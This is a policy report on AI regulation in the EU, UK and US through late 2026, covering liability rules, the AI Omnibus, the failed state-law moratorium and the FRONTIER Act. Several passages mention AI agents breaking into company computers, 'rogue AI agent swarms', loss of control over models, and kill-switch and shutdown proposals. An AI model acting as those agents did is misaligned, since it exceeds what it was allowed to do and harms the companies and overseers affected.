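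The Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, was much milder. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. A job applicant who suspected discrimination, for example, could have asked a court for the records and wouldn't have had to explain how the software worked.

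Voss became the rapporteur and was still consulting companies and campaigners in February 2025, when the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. He accused it of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies. EU law allows the Commission to withdraw a proposal that Parliament and the Council haven't adopted, provided it gives reasons that a court can review. The governments and many MEPs were unenthusiastic, but the withdrawal meant Voss never found out whether he could build a majority.

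The EU had meanwhile updated its general law on defective products to cover software, with effect from 9 December 2026. That law compensates only individuals, and only for certain losses, such as injury and property damage. A company could not use it to claim against another company whose AI agents had broken into its computers.

Such break-ins revived the subject in 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing argument over who is responsible when agents cause harm during testing, before the product is sold. Benifei was among those who wanted a new liability law. MEPs asked for one, but *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended withdrawing its earlier proposal in a debate that October. The question also divided the centrist allies of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *Von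 der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Green MEP's argument that nobody praises a phone charger as innovative when it blows up at home. MEPs cannot amend a liability law unless the Commission proposes a new one.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025 with a bill known as the AI Omnibus. The act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Under the proposal, the duties would start only after the Commission had decided that the standards and guidance were available.

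This time the co-rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Benifei was still involved but did not lead on this bill, although Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, calls him Parliament's lead negotiator on AI. The 2024 elections had also moved Parliament to the right. In 2023 it had been the institution pushing for more regulation, but now it wanted larger exemptions for industry than either the Commission or most governments did.

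| Subject | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | After a Commission decision | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Same as Parliament's |
| AI in regulated products | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to separate laws for each sector | Only machinery moves |
| Watermarks on AI content, for existing systems | February 2027 | November 2026 | December 2026 |
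| "Nudifier" apps | No new ban | Ban | Ban, also covering child sexual abuse material |

Parliament secured the fixed dates easily. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* notes that the governments had backed almost the same calendar. The full Parliament approved its position 569–45 on 26 March, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The hard part was AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act adds its high-risk duties to those laws, and manufacturers complained of double regulation. Parliament wanted to leave all twelve sectors to their own rules. Benifei objected that this would create "twelve separate compliance logics". IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus* reports that even McNamara warned that it could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". He still had to negotiate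 for Parliament's position, because a rapporteur has to defend the majority's view.

Talks broke down early on 29 April after 12 hours. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied other governments and the Commission for the industrial exemption, against his coalition partner's wishes. Germany won over France and Italy before the next round. But the deadline limited how hard the EPP could push. If the talks had failed again, the high-risk duties would have begun in August, which the EPP's allies in industry most wanted to avoid.

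The deal of 7 May exempted only machinery, so Parliament's majority gave up eleven of the twelve sectors it had wanted to exempt. It kept the delay and won extra help for medium-sized companies. The Commission must still write AI safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so the exemption changes which law applies more than it removes protection.

The left had few votes and, according to Caroli, used its influence on the nudifier ban, betting that the governments would stop the wider exemptions. The governments nearly failed to do so. The ban was also easier to win than it looked, because the governments had wanted something similar after xAI's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual deepfakes on a huge scale.

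Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Three groups to the right of the EPP supplied 135 of those abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, said his group would abstain because the bill didn't simplify enough. The Greens saw no need to reopen the act, but most of them voted for the deal. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

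Delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties could exempt some systems indefinitely, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. Recruitment software first sold in November 2027, for example, may never have to comply unless the company significantly changes it. If the duties had begun in August 2026, it would have been covered from the start. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called this "a loophole" in Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) and warned that it rewards companies for releasing risky systems early. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) underrates this effect when it calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly gained time for itself.

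Campaigners blamed lobbying. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate influence. It found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent were with non-profits. These figures show who had access, but a law about companies will always involve many meetings with them.

The postponement did not cover the rules on general-purpose models that Benifei and Tudorache had fought for. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

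### Lord Holmes's bill in the United Kingdom

British legislators can introduce their own bills, but the government controls most of the parliamentary time available to debate them. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the unelected House of Lords, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, required companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer, and made developers disclose the third-party data they used in training. It had no compute threshold and no special duties for frontier developers.

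The Lords passed Holmes's bill in May 2024. It then needed an MP to take it up in the elected House of Commons, which normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for bills that don't come from the government. MPs' own bills fill most of those days, and a single objection can stop a bill that the House hasn't had time to debate. Before Holmes's bill reached that stage, the prime minister called a general election, within weeks of the Lords vote, and every unfinished bill lapsed.

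Holmes reintroduced his bill in March 2025. The new Labour government had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill and gave his no parliamentary time. Unlike Benifei, Holmes could write the text he wanted. But British ministers could ignore his bill without having to vote against it, whereas the EU's governments needed the European Parliament's consent to get their law.

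## How did the US Senate come to reject a ban on state AI laws?

In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to blocking most of the state laws described so far. A clause in President Trump's tax and spending bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed it, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Two days earlier, a five-year version had seemed likely to pass, so the result was less certain than the final count makes it look.

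### How the ban got into a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put one covering both existing and new laws into his committee's part of the budget bill. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the clause was in a section on modernising federal computer systems, and that a late edit exempted laws with criminal penalties. The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May.

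Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, later called the clause "a messaging amendment" that he never expected to leave committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). He had reason to play it down by then, but Guthrie also admitted that he hadn't discussed the idea enough with fellow Republicans, which helps explain why so many of them later turned against it.

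Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd rule bars provisions in such bills that are mainly about something other than the budget, and the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply. A plain ban on state AI laws might well have broken the rule.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version added $500 million to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme that pays for broadband networks, and required states that wanted a share to pause their AI laws. The parliamentarian approved this on 21 June and then reopened the question. On 27 June she approved it again, as long as the condition applied only to the new $500 million, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves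 revised state AI pause* (2025) reports.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the text reached much further. She argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that officials could cancel money already promised to a state and attach the new condition when they promised it again. Cruz denied this. If the 50 states had split the money evenly, each would have had about $10 million at stake on Cruz's reading and about $850 million on Cantwell's. California could easily have given up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but few governors would have turned down $850 million.

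| | House, May | Cruz, June | Blackburn–Cruz deal, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| How it binds states | Direct ban on enforcement | Condition on broadband money | Condition on broadband money |
| Main change to exemptions | Laws with criminal penalties | General laws that don't single out AI | Child safety and likeness laws, but only without an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

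### Blackburn's deal and its collapse

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the ban since May. Her state's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices, and she said Congress shouldn't suspend such laws until it had passed a federal equivalent. She had also spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that was still waiting for a vote.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on the five-year version. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she hoped the deal would make Cruz more willing to advance her children's bill. That evening, two lawyers at LawAI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which concluded that the new text probably wouldn't protect the laws she cared about. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden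 on AI disproportionate. Any company facing enforcement could probably sue to get a ruling on this.

Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and 130 organisations signed a letter making the same point about child-safety laws. The right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. IAPP reports that she walked away when Cruz refused to remove the disputed words.

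Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already introduced an amendment that day to strike the whole provision. On Monday night she and Blackburn offered the same amendment. Cruz gave up and suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios (2025). Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

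### How much depended on one senator

Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats were united against the ban, so opponents needed four Republicans to remove it (a tie defeats an amendment). Josh Hawley of Missouri had already planned his own amendment. Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska backed Blackburn's, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy and the Congressional Record. With Blackburn, that makes four. Other Republicans may have been ready to join, but on the public evidence she could have been the deciding vote.

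She also had an unusual opportunity. The majority leader can normally keep an awkward amendment off the floor, but reconciliation bills end in a "vote-a-rama", a marathon of votes in which any senator can offer amendments. This one lasted 27 hours. Republican leaders wanted to finish before 4 July and had almost no votes to spare on the bill itself, so they had little reason to fight over an AI clause.

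Others had made it much easier for Blackburn to change sides. Deseret News (2025) reports that seventeen Republican governors had written to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, asking him to drop the ban. Forty state attorneys general opposed it too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it helped to organise 260 state legislators and more than 130 organisations against the ban. This opposition made it politically safer at home for Republican senators to reject the ban. Davis told AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that he had also texted Trump, urging him to stay neutral despite pressure from the White House AI adviser David Sacks. If his account is accurate, it would help explain why the White House accepted the Senate's decision so readily.

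The wider campaign seems to have brought the ban within a few votes of defeat, and Blackburn then seems to have decided the outcome. The five-year version might well have passed if she had kept to the deal. Without that campaign, her objection would probably have won her only an exemption. One senator has this much power only when the count is close, colleagues trust her on the subject and she can force a vote before the deadline.

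The Senate rejected the ban mainly for reasons other than AI safety. Blackburn accepted the deal when she thought it protected children and musicians, even though it would have pressured New York to abandon the newly passed RAISE Act. Transformer's editor guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would have passed, and the terms Blackburn first accepted support that guess. Safety groups such as Encode helped defeat the ban as part of a coalition mostly concerned with other harms.

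Blackburn's reversal probably weakened her position in Congress. IAPP described committee leaders in both chambers as frustrated with her, and it considered the Kids Online Safety Act much less likely to advance.

### The second attempt, through the defence bill

That autumn, technology companies and Sacks tried and failed to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence authorisation bill. On 2 December 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that Republican leaders were looking for somewhere else, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

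Scalise's remark doesn't explain much, but the defence bill was in some ways a harder route than reconciliation. The Byrd rule didn't apply, so its drafters could have written a direct ban. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which meant winning over some Democrats, and every Democrat had opposed the summer version. Republicans were also still divided. Attaching a ban that 99 senators had voted to remove five months earlier would have put a popular bill at risk for little gain.

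### What Executive Order 14365 can and cannot do

Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to act against state laws in the meantime.

A president can't repeal a state law. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override one. The order therefore relies on lawsuits, grants and agency statements, each of which has limits.

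| Tool | What the order tells officials to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Challenge state AI laws in court | The law stays in force unless a court blocks it |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws | The list has no legal effect of its own |
| Federal grants | Deny listed states some broadband money, and consider making other grants depend on non-enforcement | Agencies can add only conditions that federal law allows |
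| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | Congress may never have given it power over AI developers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state rules on AI outputs | A policy statement doesn't bind the courts |

The grant conditions revive Cruz's method without a vote in Congress. They apply to "non-deployment" funds, the broadband money left over once a state has paid to build its networks. A state that lost money could argue that Congress had considered and rejected a similar condition. Courts usually give rejected proposals limited weight, but the administration would still need a law that permits the condition.

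The FCC standard could matter most for frontier developers, because California, New York and Illinois all rely on published frameworks and incident reports. A valid federal disclosure rule could replace much of what those states require. The order gave the FTC until March 2026 to issue its statement, but the agency did not vote until July to seek comments on a draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

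The order's exemption for child-safety laws applies only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, as do its exemptions for data centres and for states' own use of AI. People often describe the order itself as exempting child-safety laws, but nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over one.

The order has probably influenced states more through the threat of federal action, as in Colorado and Utah, than through any change in the law. California, New York and Illinois went ahead despite the order.

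### The framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the proposal that the order had asked for, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a four-page list of requests to Congress and has no legal force. It would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over how their own agencies use AI.

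States could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer when someone else used its model unlawfully. Together these limits would remove the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and would rule out much of the liability that SB 1047 proposed.

The framework offers very little in exchange on catastrophic risk. It recommends that Congress ensure national-security agencies understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers. It doesn't propose that developers publish a safety framework, report incidents or hire an auditor, and it recommends against creating any new federal body to regulate AI. Congress could add such duties, but a law that followed the framework closely would replace three state safety laws with almost no binding requirements for companies.

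It would also override other state laws that impose "undue burdens", wording close to that which ended Blackburn's deal. Blackburn had published her own draft federal law two days earlier, which fits her objection in 2025 to suspending state laws before Congress had replaced them. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her draft broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the legal protection of online platforms.

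### One national rule or state authority

The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models. The strictest large state can effectively set the rule for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon may also require classified information and specialists that most states lack. A federal law could cover every developer, give one agency all the incident reports and let the government negotiate with other countries on the same terms.

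Industry groups talk more about cost. The American Innovators Network, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, called the patchwork of state rules "a complete barrier to entry" for start-ups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. The cost argument is reasonable for laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses, but weak for the frontier laws, because they mostly exempt small companies and three states share most of the text.

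Supporters of state authority point out that Congress hasn't acted. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that it was the states that had passed laws to protect children and copyright. A ten-year ban would also be very long given how fast AI changes. A state that gets a law wrong can fix it fairly quickly, as Colorado did, and the mistake affects fewer people than a federal one would. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, told AP that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules.

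The two sides also disagree about how a moratorium would affect Congress. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, saw it as a "hand-forcing mechanism" that would push Congress to write national rules. It would more likely reduce the pressure on Congress, because with state laws suspended, a company that wanted no regulation would only need to keep Congress from passing anything. While state laws remain in force, the same company has a reason to support a federal law that replaces them. Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium, said in 2026 that he hoped to skip it and pass federal rules and limits on states in one bill.

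Whether preemption would make people safer depends heavily on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Replacing three state laws with a federal one that required audits and fast incident reports could make people safer, because it would apply in all 50 states, but replacing them with the March framework would not. Floor preemption, which Obernolte's FRONTIER Act was moving towards by November 2026, would reduce the risk of ending up with weaker protections by leaving stronger state laws in force, though companies would still face more than one set of rules.

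## Why has Congress not passed an AI safety law?

By 1 December 2026, members of Congress had been working on AI safety for three years, but neither chamber had voted on a bill to make developers manage catastrophic risks, despite public support for more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But members disagreed about whether a federal law should replace state ones, Republican leaders in the House wouldn't schedule a vote, and President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill. The November elections gave Democrats the power to schedule votes in both chambers, but Trump can still veto a bill.

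### Schumer's forums and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, invited technology executives, researchers and campaigners to closed forums on AI. In 2024 a bipartisan working group he had formed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, the Associated Press reported. The group left Senate committees to write any laws. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in November 2026 that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything".

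President Biden had asked Congress for AI legislation and would probably have signed a moderate bill. But Republicans had taken control of the House in January 2023, before the forums began, so faster work in the Senate might well have failed to produce a law.

In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much more demanding measure, S. 2938. It would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems and require developers to take part. The government would then have its own evidence about a model, whereas the state laws rely mainly on what companies publish and, in Illinois, on auditors the companies hire.

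The bill had still not received a vote a year later. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote. They cited break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that industry-led evaluations weren't enough.

### The 269-page draft

The most developed federal proposal came from two House members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI and chairs the House Republican Policy Committee. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had worked mainly on transparency rules for online platforms. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it.

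The draft offered national safety rules in exchange for limits on the states. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes it as raising the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to national standards. The draft also added licensed auditors, who would check large developers every six months. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit and transparency duties would expire at the same time unless Congress renewed them. If Congress did nothing, states would get their powers back, which made the draft a smaller risk for them than the ten-year ban the Senate had rejected 99–1.

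Readers disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says that laws such as Illinois's SB 315 would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were the most at risk. FPF's reading is more convincing, because those laws deal largely with what developers do before they release a model. FPF also raises the harder case of a chatbot law that regulates a product's use but might require the company to change how it trains the model. A court would have to decide whether that law regulated development.

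The consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, objected to the limits on states, while two software trade associations supported the draft. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's failed bill, was among them.

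Opposition from House Democrats mattered more for the bill's prospects. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. He and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Charlie Bullock of LawAI considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he thought its preemption of state laws would make it harmful overall. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the case for fixing it.

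### Eleven bills and up to eight committees

The draft covered so many subjects, from teacher training to cybersecurity, that a single bill might have gone to up to eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. So Obernolte and Trahan split most of the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

This worked well for the less controversial parts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but is inconsistent about whether that meant all 11. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

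The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred even this narrower bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and also to the Science Committee for the parts within its remit. Splitting the package let members approve research and education bills while the argument over state laws remained unresolved.

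### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing the draft. They had made it stricter in several ways.

| Feature | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10^26 operations; extra duties in two tiers, set by revenue and AI spending |
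| Duty or limit on release | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same, plus a federal power to suspend a model in an emergency |
| Audits | Every six months, by a licensed body | Yearly for large developers; licensed bodies also assess the very largest at least every six months |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent threat to life |
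| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Enforcer | Federal and state attorneys general | US attorney general, and state ones who opt in |

The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over those three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit under the Act, but California's SB 53 would require neither because the start-up's revenue is too low. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent only $900 million on AI over three years would be covered by SB 53 but would not count as a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act.

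Officials could raise these thresholds and the compute threshold, but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The incident rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) go further than any enacted state law. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody had been hurt. Sponsors in California and New York had given up similar clauses. The bill would also impose daily fines, so a developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

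The strongest new check would require each of the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Besides checking whether the developer had followed its own framework, as in Illinois, the organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but it would have broad immunity from lawsuits over a disaster unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

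The bill calls safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that only means comparing expected values, it could permit a lot of danger. For example, if a model had expected benefits of $100 billion and a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $50 billion and its safeguards would count as adequate. Regulators might write stricter rules, but a company with a profitable model could use this definition to make a good argument against them.

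The bill also doesn't require a developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that employees could report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but the bill would not protect them if their employer then fired them. Without that protection, incident reporting is less reliable, because staff are often the only people who know that a company has failed to report an incident.

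### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state frontier laws gives officials this power.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. Before that, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The order lapses by 15 April unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew the final order only after making a new finding.

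A developer couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. A judge could then overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. This lets the government act quickly, but leaves a company with little protection against a bad decision for up to six weeks.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans. But the power would depend on a commerce secretary willing to use it, and the president can fire the secretary at any time.

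### The preemption clause

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the Act's targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

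This clause is narrower than the one in the draft, but it has no end date. Some of the strongest state proposals do not fall clearly within the three areas, so California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, and so might the power to order shutdowns, which Newsom's advisers recommended in November.

The timing is a more serious problem. The limits on states would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and longer to hire a licensed verifier. California could lose the power to enforce its rules before the federal ones took effect. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in a press release carried by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked the sponsors to close this gap. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that courts might strike down the federal rules after the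 bill had displaced the state ones.

The clause on incident reports is also broader than the federal reporting duty. It covers any AI model, while the duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations. A state might therefore be unable to require reports about a smaller but dangerous model, even though no federal law required them.

Still, the revised bill won over some critics of the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed it after negotiating changes with Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was more cautious in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a letter signed on 16 September and published by ARI (2026), both groups asked Senate leaders for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that left stronger state laws in place.

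### Trahan's revisions of 19 November

Sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that gave the bill's critics much of what they wanted. It would change the preemption clause to floor preemption, which leaves stronger state laws in force. It would also expand independent verification, set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That last power would fill the gap Fathom had identified between a verifier's advice and an emergency order.

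Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan hadn't released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was stronger. That is obvious when one law sets a 72-hour deadline and another sets 15 days, but much harder to judge when a state has weaker audits and heavier fines.

Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to Politico, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

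The original deal offered Republicans and technology companies a single set of rules, and floor preemption removes most of that benefit. After January, Trahan will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, so losing Obernolte's support would matter little there. It could matter much more in the Senate, where Democrats will still need Republican support.

### The Senate draft

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would have been tougher in some ways than the FRONTIER Act. The negotiators included John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to freeze state AI laws a year earlier. Amy Klobuchar was the main Democrat. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the bill as a revision of one Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023.

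The senators had not published a text of their proposal, and aides and lobbyists described its terms anonymously. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

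Wiener left two central parts of SB 1047 out of SB 53: a duty of care and a limit on release. Senate Republicans were now considering both for a federal bill that would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI-assisted nuclear or biological weapons. In public, Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats, a narrower description than the aides gave. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as a "reasonable" precaution, so the negotiators may still have been far from agreement.

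*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. But by November, Cruz was saying he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

### Kill switches and a ban on superintelligence

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to keep a way to suspend or shut them down. This requirement is easier to agree on than a general safety standard, but a shutdown control helps only if its operators notice the danger in time.

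In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a far more radical measure, a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", which they defined partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A ban would directly address the risk of losing control of AI, but officials would need a way to tell when a system under development was approaching superintelligence. The definition is also broad enough that companies and regulators would probably disagree about whether existing models met it.

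### Did the summer's incidents open a window?

The July break-in at Hugging Face and later warnings from AI researchers brought catastrophic risk to the top of the congressional agenda. A rough count of the main 2025–26 bills on severe AI risks shows little progress since then. The count excludes the research and education bills that the Science Committee approved.

| Stage reached | Before the July incidents became public | Afterwards, to 1 December 2026 |
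|---|---|---|
| Published or announced, not introduced | 1: the Great American AI Act draft | 3: the Sanders–Casar ban, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the Senate draft |
| Introduced | 1: Hawley–Blumenthal | 2: the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Approved by a committee | 0 | 0 |
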